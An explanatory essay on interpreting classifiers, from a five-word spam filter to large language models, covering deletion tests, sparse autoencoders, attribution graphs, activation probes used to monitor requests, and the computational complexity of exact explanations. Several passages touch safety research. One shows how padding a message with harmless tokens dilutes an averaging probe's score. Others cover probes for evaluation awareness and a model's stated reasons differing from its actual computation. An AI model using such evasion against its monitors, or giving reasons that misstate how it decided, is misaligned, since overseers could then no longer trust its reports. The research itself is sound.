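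The cause was probably too much information. In the fourth experiment, seeing the weights was almost no disadvantage for participants who also saw a note that these apartments were unusual. In the third, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. A mail program could similarly ask recipients whether a message looks like spam before showing them the filter's reasons.

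In the first experiment, seeing a simple model's weights also didn't make people follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments. Doing so would have helped them, since their own estimates were less accurate than the model's.

Explanations seem to help more when people are poor at the task themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people classified texts with a model's help. In one, they looked for deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations added little information beyond their own judgment and the model's prediction. The test of EluciDebug's users fits this pattern, since the gain came from words they would not have guessed. For spam, this suggests that explanations help more with a carefully forged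 bank message, which a recipient might otherwise believe, than with an obvious lottery scam.

### Trust and satisfaction

In Smith-Renner and colleagues' study, participants who saw explanations of the weak classifier's decisions trusted it less, felt more frustrated and were less willing to use it. The highlighted words had exposed the poor basis for its decisions. The second experiment used a classifier trained on 200 messages that was 94.4% accurate. Explanations then had no clear overall effect on trust or frustration, although people felt they understood the classifier better.

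The weak classifier misfiled almost one message in four, so users were right to trust it less when it showed its reasons, though a designer who wanted satisfied users might prefer to hide them. A trust rating is useful only alongside the model's accuracy, because an explanation that makes people trust a bad filter does harm.

People's sense of how well they understand a classifier can also be wrong. In the first experiment, 53% of the participants who had given no corrections expected the classifier to correctly file a message it had previously misfiled, although it had learned nothing in between. Hase and Bansal's students rated the quality of each explanation, but their ratings did not predict how much it would help them in the test with edited inputs.

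### Explanations in sentences

Newer studies test explanations that a language model writes as ordinary text. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched a program act and predicted its next move, then read an explanation and predicted again. They were significantly more accurate with the language model's explanations than with no explanation or with two simpler kinds, and about as accurate as with explanations by human experts. Most explanations that highlight words have helped less, but the task here was different. A sentence can summarise the behaviour of a program that follows a regular pattern, whereas a filter's verdict may depend on many small weights with no pattern behind them.

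Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use language models as readers instead. But results from machine readers may not hold for people. Pruthi and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict their film review classifier's output. With 1,000 training examples, one network was right 93.9% of the time if it learned from attention highlights and 91.5% without them. Their crowd workers showed no such benefit from the same kind of highlight. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as readers can bypass the explanation, which makes their score a poor measure of the explanation's quality. One safeguard is to repeat part of the test with people, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does for explanations that the language model GPT-4 gave of its own answers.

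## How much harder is it to explain a large neural network's verdict?

Suppose someone pastes the club secretary's raffle announcement into a large language model and asks, "Is this message spam? Answer yes or no." Unlike the five-word filter, the model can use word order and words such as "raffle" and "entry", so it has a better chance of classifying the message correctly. But its answer is much harder to explain, only partly because the model is so large.

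### From message to answer

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then updates these lists in stages called layers. One part of a layer, called attention, moves information between tokens, so the list for "raffle" can reflect the word "winner" before it. Another part works on each token's list separately. Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular input on the way to its output.

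After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are the difference between two of these scores:

log-odds = score of "yes" − score of "no"

Each score is a weighted sum of the final activations, so the difference between two scores is also a weighted sum. The last step of a language model is therefore a linear classifier, like the five-word filter, but it adds up thousands of activations computed by earlier layers rather than evidence from words.

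Nobody has to guess at these numbers. In the podcast interview *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, points out that they all sit on chips in data centres where people can look at them. The difficulty is knowing what they mean. The model differs from the filter in four ways:

| | Five-word filter | Large language model |
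|---|---|---|
| Do the parts have names? | Yes, each is a word | Mostly not |
| Do their effects add up? | Yes, with the same weights in every message | Only if part of the calculation is held fixed for one message |
| Is there an exact account that a person can use? | Yes, a sum of five numbers | An exact account exists, but it runs to billions of multiplications |
| How can anyone check a claimed explanation? | By redoing the sum | By changing the message or the activations and comparing the effect with the prediction |

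### Deleting words still works

Deleting words requires only the model's outputs, so it works on a language model as well as on a filter. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, measure a word's importance by erasing it and comparing the effects on two possible answers. If q is the model's score for an answer, the importance of "winner" is

[q(yes) − q(yes without "winner")] − [q(no) − q(no without "winner")].

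This is how much erasing "winner" lowers the log-odds of "yes". For the five-word filter, the same calculation gives 3.00, which is the word's contribution.

The second answer matters because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Yin and Neubig's example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early language model, continues with "barking". Methods that explain "barking" alone usually highlight the word just before it, "from", which mainly shows that a verb ending in "-ing" should follow. Asking why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog", and asking why it didn't choose "walking" highlights "stop".

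Yin and Neubig tested this on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word matters. Explanations that compared two answers agreed with the grammar better than those that considered only one, which were sometimes no better than random. The comparisons also made people significantly better at guessing which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. Participants could see the explanation while they guessed, which makes this an easier test than Hase and Bansal's. The models had at most 2.7 billion learned numbers, which is small by current standards. For the spam question, the obvious comparison is between "yes" and "no".

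But in a large neural network, the effects of deleting words no longer have to add up. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if a message offers a prize, and either "free" or "winner" is enough for it to detect the offer. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, so each gets an importance of zero, yet deleting both reverses the verdict. The search for removal sets can still find the pair, but the results of single deletions don't help guide it.

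Deletion also takes more computation. For a message with 200 different words, testing each word takes 200 runs of the model, and testing each pair takes 19,900 more. The results are also harder to interpret. Deleting "winner" from a bag of words leaves an ordinary bag of words, but deleting it from a sentence can leave "the of the raffle gets free entry", and the network's output may change because of the broken grammar.

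### More concepts than units

Deleting words can show which ones an answer depended on, but not what the network did with them. That would be easier to find out if each of the network's units, often called neurons, stood for one concept, but most units respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

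Here is how two units could represent three concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| lottery | 1 | 0 |
| invoice | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's numbers, adds the products, and replaces any negative total with zero. A text about a lottery sets the units to 1 and 0, so the lottery detector gives 1 and the others give 0. A text about a lottery and football sets them to 0.5 and −0.87, so the lottery and football detectors each give 0.5 and the invoice detector gives 0. If all three concepts occur at once, they cancel and the network detects none of them. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time. The units have no sensible names, since unit 1 goes up for lotteries and down for both invoices and football.

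A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the concepts. It has many more outputs than the original network has units, and each output, here called an internal feature, has its own direction, like a row of the table. For a list of activations x, the autoencoder calculates a strength for each internal feature, f₁, f₂ and so on, which is zero or positive. It then tries to rebuild the activations from the directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

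x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on every active feature, weighted by λ. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe each text with few features. Every direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

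With λ = 0.2, the loss would be 1 if the autoencoder described the lottery text with no features, and 0.2 if it used the lottery feature at full strength. Reducing the strength to 0.9 would lower the loss slightly, to 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so the autoencoder tends to understate the concept a little even when it has found the right direction.

The loss is lower for short descriptions, whether or not they match concepts that people use. In the sports club's mail, lotteries and football might often occur together. Describing such a message with two features at full strength adds 0.4 to the loss, but a single feature for "lottery and football" adds only 0.2. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the related problem of features that are narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. They wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with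 "during", but found no internal feature that was active on all of them.

The autoencoder's features don't come with names either. People, or another language model, label each feature after looking at texts in which it is strongly active. These labels can be wrong even where the meaning is unusually clear. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the mistake because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A feature for spam can't be tested as completely, because nobody can list every message that might be spam.

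### Tracing one answer through the network

Even with correct labels, a list of active features doesn't explain how the network got from the message to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues connect the features in an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others on one prompt. They use a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the network's layers compute. Like the autoencoder's loss, its loss adds a penalty for active features to the reconstruction error. The largest one they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

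They build the graph in six steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the active features. In the largest transcoder for Haiku, an average of 235 are active per token.
2. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real network's, add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
3. Freeze the attention, so that information moves between tokens exactly as it did in this run.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one by multiplying its strength by the weight that connects them.
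5. Remove the features and connections with little influence on the answer. With the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
6. Group related features by hand and label the groups.

Step 4 uses the same arithmetic as the five-word filter. With attention frozen, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input. The graph is a stack of small linear classifiers that feed one another. But attention changes from prompt to prompt, so the graph's weights hold for this prompt only, whereas the filter adds 3.00 for "winner" in every message that contains it.

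In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, which matched the graph. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model takes an intermediate step like the one in the graph, because swapping the state features would not have changed the answer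 this way if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

Ameisen and colleagues got mixed results from a broader test. They compared the influence between pairs of features in their graphs with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but much worse after several layers. The tests in individual case studies were also fairly lenient, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and picked the range of layers where the effect was largest.

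The replacement does not fully match the original either. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the two agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. That figure excludes the easiest prompts, where the original was at least 80% confident, and those where the original was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

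Some of the graph's omissions would matter for spam. The graph takes attention as given, so it doesn't explain why information moved from one token to another. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model chose B because it had internally marked B as correct, but not how it knew that 1945 was right. If the model were asked "Is this message (A) spam or (B) legitimate?", the graph could likewise show that it had marked A as correct, but not why.

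When a request for password-stealing software was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused. Spammers disguise words in the same way. The graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature that something else suppressed. A sufficient reason for the five-word filter's verdict can also include the absence of "invoice", but finding that missing word means checking only five words rather than tens of millions of features.

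The method has spread beyond Anthropic. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring internal features, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend it.

### Networks with most connections removed

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read, as Rudin recommends for simpler models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small language models that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained at OpenAI on Python code, forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit was connected to few others and was less able to mix concepts.

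They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each one. In one task, a model had to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and attention copies that information to the end of the text.

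The tests for these circuits resemble the explanations of a filter's verdict. Gao and colleagues fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task, so the circuit was enough. When they fixed the units in the circuit instead, performance collapsed. These tests guarantee less than a sufficient reason does, because they only show that the circuit performs well on examples of the task.

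Researchers also used their understanding of a circuit to predict new mistakes. The circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging over all the text so far, so they expected a long enough list to dilute the average and produce the wrong closing bracket. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary networks of similar ability. Predicting new mistakes correctly is more convincing evidence for a circuit diagram than fitting the examples used to draw it.

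The circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of equal ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary networks. But sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way. Even in their small models, each of the three circuits they studied by hand took a researcher roughly a day's work to interpret.

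### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to add "and explain why" to the question. The output might be that the message promises a prize and asks the reader to click a link. This is easy to read, but the model may have learned to write such sentences from articles about scams, so they may not describe how it classified the message.

A language model's explanation of how it adds two numbers can differ from how it actually adds them. In the interview with Batson, the host, Kevin Frazier, recalls that Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add two numbers and explain how it did so. It described the method taught in schools, adding the final digits and carrying the one. Ameisen and colleagues traced what happens inside the model when it calculates 36 + 59. One path works out that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5, others estimate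 the total, and the model combines the results to get 95. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as the graph would suggest if the final digit came from 9 + 9 and the tens digit from the estimate. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same logic predicts, so they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

According to Batson, the model learned to add and learned to describe addition separately. Its training text contained many examples of people carrying the one, but no descriptions of the model's own method. This is one task in one model, so it shows that a model's stated reasons can be wrong, but not how often they are. The same separation seems likely for spam, since people have written a lot about how to recognise it and nothing about how a particular network does.

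The order of the verdict and the reason also matters, because a language model produces one token at a time and uses everything it has already written to produce the next. A reason written after the verdict can't have influenced it, but one written first becomes part of the input and may affect the verdict. Even then, the network may already have settled on an answer before writing the reason.

A user can test a model's stated reason like any other claim about what mattered. If the stated reason is a link in the message, the user can remove the link and ask again in a new conversation. If the log-odds barely change, the link probably wasn't important, unless another part of the message was enough by itself. If they fall sharply, the link mattered, but the test doesn't show whether the model treated it as a sign of fraud or merely of advertising.

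### A spam filter made of activations

A linear probe makes it possible to study the missing names separately from the other difficulties. It is a linear classifier whose inputs are the activations of another network. To build a spam probe, one would run a language model on labelled mail, record its activations at one layer, and fit a logistic regression to them. In the simplest version, the score of a message with n tokens is

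score = b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n,

where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, w is the list of weights, w·xⱼ is the sum of the activations times their weights, and b is a constant. The probe compares the score with a threshold, as a spam filter does.

Companies now use probes to monitor requests to language models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. Like Sahami and colleagues, they chose the threshold to avoid false alarms above all. Their best probes did about as well as separate language models that classified the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

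Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations to answer the user, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) explains. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe using all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a model with 27 billion weights takes roughly 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than 0.001 per cent to the computation.

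A probe of this kind can be explained exactly. It has about 188,000 weights, more than the 70,000-word filter, but their contributions still add up to the score. However, the largest item in the list might read "activation 2,317 in layer 20: +0.4", which would be faithful but meaningless to the recipient of a blocked message.

The formula also allows a more readable list, which shows each token's share of the score. Tokens are pieces of words, and each share is exact because the score is an average over tokens. But the share for "click" doesn't measure only that word's contribution, because its activations also carry information from the words before it. Deleting "click" would change the activations at every later token too. Lindsey and colleagues found an extreme case in a rhyming poem, where features for the planned last word of the second line were active on the line break before that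 line. A list of token shares would have highlighted the line break. In the five-word filter, by contrast, deleting a word changes the score by exactly that word's share.

Averaging also causes errors. Suppose a message has 50 tokens that score +4 each and 50 that score −1. The average is 1.5, and a probe with a threshold of zero blocks the message. Adding 900 harmless tokens at −1 lowers the average to −0.75, and the message gets through, much as hidden prose helped an advertisement get past Norton's filter. Kramár and colleagues found that earlier types of probe, trained on short prompts, did badly on long ones. The design they selected passes the activations through a small neural network, then uses the highest average from any stretch of ten tokens. This design handles long prompts better, and a reader can look up which stretch determined the score, but the score is no longer a sum of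 contributions from the activations.

Developers have to test whether a probe detects what they think it does, because nobody can judge its inputs by reading them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes probes meant to detect whether a language model represents its situation as a test or as real use. The researchers trained one probe on each of 80 layers with each of six data sets, 480 in all, and selected the best for each data set. They compared these with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens, and with random probes. A spam probe needs the same checks. If the spam in its training mail was mostly long, it might have learned to measure length, and unlike the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting", that mistake wouldn't be visible in a list of its inputs.

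With a sparse autoencoder, the probe can use a few labelled internal features instead of raw activations, which makes it resemble a spam filter again. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, using activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a choice of five standard methods, including logistic regression, would improve results.

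With plenty of balanced training data, choosing probes by their validation results selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also brought no consistent gain when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance when they were in another language.

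The labels did help to diagnose the probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the probe's available features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the features by relevance and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This improved results on unfamiliar texts in two of the three tasks they examined. Ribeiro and colleagues' crowd workers similarly removed irrelevant words, but with this method someone first has to label the features correctly. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that simpler methods could provide many of the same insights, so probes with named inputs are convenient but may be somewhat less accurate.

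### Size, interaction and missing names

The 70,000-word filter is large, but its parts have names and their effects add together. Reading its full explanation would be tedious, but anyone can pick out the words that mattered in one message and check them. Size may not be the main obstacle to explaining neural networks. When Gao and colleagues made their networks larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same, the networks became more capable and easier to interpret. But they have not managed to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

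A linear probe's arithmetic is as simple as the spam filter's, and a computer can sort its contributions instantly, but the result means nothing to a reader because the probe's inputs have no names. Labelled internal features restore some meaning, though the labels may be wrong and the features never fully reconstruct the network's activations.

Interaction between features makes explanation harder even when the inputs are named words. Martens and Provost's search still found sets of words whose removal changed a nonlinear classifier's verdict, but it could no longer guarantee finding the smallest set. In a language model, an explanation of one answer also may not apply to the next. A feature that pushed towards "yes" in one message may do nothing in another, because attention moves its information elsewhere. This probably matters most to an engineer who needs to predict what the network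 will do with new mail, while missing names matter most to a recipient who wants to know about one message.

In a large network, these difficulties make one another worse. Because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, the units can't each be named after a single concept. A person could label a handful of features and trace their interactions by hand, but not millions of them.

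### What a large network makes easier

A large network may be easier to explain than the filter in one respect. "It looks like a lottery scam" was an unfaithful explanation of the five-word filter's verdict because that filter has no feature for scams. A language model may well have one, so the explanation people find most natural could also be true. It would be short because the network had already combined dozens of words into a concept the reader understands.

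*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that networks contain concepts people can read. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates a language model's intermediate activations into words from its vocabulary. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. Applying this average to new activations gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce.

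When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In another example, it showed the model recognising that some web search results contained a prompt injection, which is text written to manipulate a language model. Recognising such text is similar to what a mail filter does. The researchers could also change the activations for particular words and observe the effect on the model's behaviour, so the lists can be tested in the same way as an attribution graph.

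The lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, although extensions cover some longer phrases. Its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. Anthropic also says in its summary of the research that the part of the activations the lens reveals is not involved in most of what the model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts. If recognising an obvious lottery scam is equally routine for the model, the words the lens shows may have little to do with the verdict.

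## How does the cost of an exact explanation grow with the model?

Testing every pair of words in a 200-word message takes about 20,000 runs of a language model, which is slow but possible. An explanation with a guarantee can take far more computation. Proving that "winner" and "free" are enough for rejection, whatever else a message contains, means showing that no combination of other words would change the decision. For the five-word filter, one sum is enough to check this. For neural networks, every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of words.

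### What the complexity classes mean for someone waiting

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the worst-case work grows with the size of the input. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, so doubling the vocabulary might multiply the wait by two, four or eight. Sorting 70,000 weights takes about a million comparisons, or a thousandth of a second on a computer that does a billion steps per second.

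With exponential growth, however, each extra word doubles the running time. If the same computer tested one combination per step, it would need a second for 30 words, 36 years for 60 and 40 trillion years for 100. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more words in the same time.

The harder classes differ in what someone can check quickly:

- In NP, a "yes" is easy to check. If someone claims that changing three particular words reverses a verdict, one run of the classifier settles it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and all known methods for such problems can take exponential time. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.
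- In coNP, a "no" is easy to check. One delivered message with "winner" and "free" refutes the claim that the two words guarantee rejection, but a true claim may have no short proof.
- At the next level up, written Σ₂ᵖ, even checking a proposed answer can be as hard as a coNP problem. A program with an instant solver for NP problems might still have to call it exponentially often.
- The class #P covers counting problems, which ask how many solutions exist and not just whether there is one. Researchers believe it is harder still.

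Nobody has proved that these classes really differ, but most computer scientists assume that they do.

### Four questions about three kinds of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classifiers by how hard it is to answer the same questions about each. All the features are yes-or-no facts. The paper's decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, as long as no path tests the same feature twice. Its multilayer networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero.

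| Question | Linear classifier | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these facts enough for the verdict? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What is the smallest change that reverses the verdict? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many inputs with these facts does the model accept? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

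For a linear classifier, the first three questions are easy because each word always changes the score by the same amount. A program can therefore sort the possible changes by size once and make the largest first. This works for adding words as well as deleting them.

A small invented network shows how a hidden layer, a layer of units between the input and the output, defeats this method. The network rejects a message unless it contains at least one word from each of six pairs: "regards" and "agenda", "regards" and "minutes", "regards" and "venue", "agenda" and "Tuesday", "minutes" and "attached", "venue" and "parking". For each pair, one hidden unit computes

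h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The unit outputs 1 if both words are missing and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the six units and rejects the message if the total is above zero.

An empty message scores 6. Adding "regards" lowers the score by 3, more than any other word, so sorting would put it first. The three remaining pairs have no words in common, so the sender would have to add three more words, four in all. But "agenda", "minutes" and "venue" are enough by themselves. The word that lowers the score most on its own isn't in this smaller group, because each word's effect depends on the others.

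Anyone can solve this example by trial and error. With thousands of pairs, it becomes an NP-complete puzzle called vertex cover, which is like placing the fewest guards at street corners so that every street has a guard on at least one end. Barceló and colleagues prove that a program that quickly found the smallest change for every network could also quickly solve every vertex cover puzzle.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still. There are exponentially many groups of facts to consider, and checking each one means showing that no message with those facts gets the opposite verdict.

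These results already hold for networks with a few layers, so they don't show that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. Barceló and colleagues find a difference through a finer analysis of networks whose weights have limited precision. Under a further unproven assumption, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six.

### Where a tree is harder than a linear classifier

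Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree, but finding the smallest change that reverses the verdict is easy. Both problems depend on the tree's end points with the opposite verdict. For a message to reach one of them, every fact about the message that conflicts with the path there would have to change. A program can count these conflicts for each such end point, and the lowest count is the size of the smallest change.

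A sufficient reason has to block all of those end points, so for each path it must include at least one fact that conflicts with it. One fact may block several paths, and when looking for the fewest facts that block them all, the choice that looks best at first may again be wrong.

Counting is easier for the tree because each end point covers a known share of the possible messages, and the shares add up. For a linear classifier, a program has to count the combinations of weights that exceed the threshold, which is #P-complete. This is easier if the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, because the program can fill in a table of totals, as in Izza and Marques-Silva's method. It can also approximate the count to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, neither approach works for networks in general.

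### The price of exact Shapley values

Computing a Shapley value from its definition requires the model's average output for every group of known features. The four words in the example message form 16 groups, but for 70,000 words the number of groups has 21,073 digits. For a linear score, the closed form requires only one multiplication per word.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) worked out when other models allow such shortcuts. If the features are independent, computing exact SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. The method computes that average for different feature frequencies, then solves a set of linear equations.

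A program can compute the average of a linear score just by plugging in the average value of each feature. For a decision tree, it multiplies each leaf's output by the probability of reaching that leaf and adds up the results. Exact SHAP values therefore take polynomial time to compute for linear scores, decision trees and random forests when the features are independent.

Logistic regression and naive Bayes lose this advantage if their output is a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the average probability of a logistic regression is #P-hard, even if each feature is present in half of all inputs. Explaining the probability is much harder than explaining the score, even though converting the score into a probability takes only one step.

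Two messages scored by the five-word filter show why. The example message scores 3.69, and a message with none of the five words scores −0.41. Their average score is 1.64, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. But their probabilities are 0.976 and 0.400, which average only 0.69, because the curve that converts scores into probabilities levels off near 1. To find the average probability, a program therefore needs the frequency of each total score, not just the frequency of each word. It can go through all 32 possible messages when there are five words, but there are far too many to go through when there are 70,000.

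The connection with counting is clearer when the weights are very large. The probability is then almost 0 below the threshold and almost 1 above it, so its average is nearly the share of messages above the threshold. If we moved the threshold slightly, we could work out how many messages have one exact total from the change in the average. Van den Broeck and colleagues base their proof on a similar problem, counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

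Computing exact SHAP values for the verdict alone is also #P-complete, according to *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025). For the same filter, exact SHAP values are therefore easy to compute for the score but may be infeasible for both the probability and the verdict. Rounding the weights can make the verdict's SHAP values feasible to compute again if each feature has only a few possible values.

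Exact SHAP values also become hard to compute if the features depend on one another and the method averages only over messages that match the known features. For example, a filter might ignore the text and copy a "spam" stamp from an earlier server. If words occur independently within stamped mail and within unstamped mail, as naive Bayes assumes, deciding whether a feature's SHAP value exceeds a given number is NP-hard even for this trivial filter. When the method knows some of the words but not the stamp, the expected output is the probability of a stamp given those words. This is a naive Bayes probability, so it follows the same logistic curve as before.

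Van den Broeck and colleagues show that exact SHAP values are #P-hard to compute even when the training data is used as the distribution, although a program can then compute the model's average output in one pass through the data. Lundberg and others published the TreeSHAP algorithm in 2020 to compute SHAP values on decision trees. It is incorrect as stated for dependent features, and the problem it was meant to solve is #P-hard by the same result.

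### Explaining the whole classifier

A smallest sufficient reason explains the verdict on one message, but an engineer might ask which words the filter could ignore without changing any verdict. The five-word filter has no such words, since each one can change the verdict on at least one message. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compared how much computation it takes to answer such questions about a whole classifier and about a single input.

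For a linear classifier, finding the smallest set of features that determines every verdict is coNP-complete, although finding the smallest set that determines a single verdict takes polynomial time. A word with a weight of 0.01 matters only if some combination of other words brings the score within 0.01 of the threshold. With thousands of weights, finding out whether such a combination exists can be very hard, even though the table of weights is a complete global explanation.

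For decision trees and neural networks, the question about the whole classifier is easier than the question about a single input. For a tree, it takes polynomial time, while the single-input question is NP-complete. For a network, it is coNP-complete, while the single-input question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A single input can have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which no feature can be removed, but a classifier has only one such set that works for all inputs. That set contains every feature that can change the verdict on at least one input, so a program can test features one by one instead of searching through groups.

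### How much structure keeps explanations cheap?

Generalized additive models, which replace each weight with a curve, keep much of the linear classifier's advantage. To find a smallest sufficient reason, a program needs only the lowest and highest points of each curve, and can then sort the features as before. Bassan and colleagues show in their study of additive models that this works for any kind of curve if each feature has only a few possible values, because the program can try every value.

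If a feature can take any numerical value, the difficulty of finding its curve's extremes depends on the kind of curve. They are easy to find for curves made of joined polynomials. In neural additive models, a small neural network computes each curve, and finding the extremes can be a hard problem. Grouping values into ranges, as SpamBayes does with the number of recipients, avoids this difficulty.

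A neural additive model is still easier to explain than an ordinary network. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), a program can find a smallest sufficient reason using a number of verifier calls proportional to the number of features. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a given range. But if the model also has terms that combine features, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even when each term is limited to a small, fixed number of features.

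Refaeli and colleagues recover some of the lost speed with a stricter kind of sufficient reason, in which each term takes its worst value separately. In one of their examples, two terms share a feature. They contribute −2 and 3 if the feature is absent, and 3 and −2 if it is present, so the total is 1 either way and the feature can't change the verdict. The stricter test counts the feature as absent in the first term and present in the second, which gives −4, so the explanation has to include the feature. Such explanations are always valid but may be longer than necessary. When few terms share features, the program can find a smallest ordinary sufficient reason instead.

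### The largest networks with proofs

For general networks, programs usually produce an explanation with no superfluous features, though it may not be the smallest. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the standard method, which starts with all the features, tries removing them one at a time, and uses a verifier to check each time whether the rest are still sufficient. The result can depend on the order in which the program tries the features.

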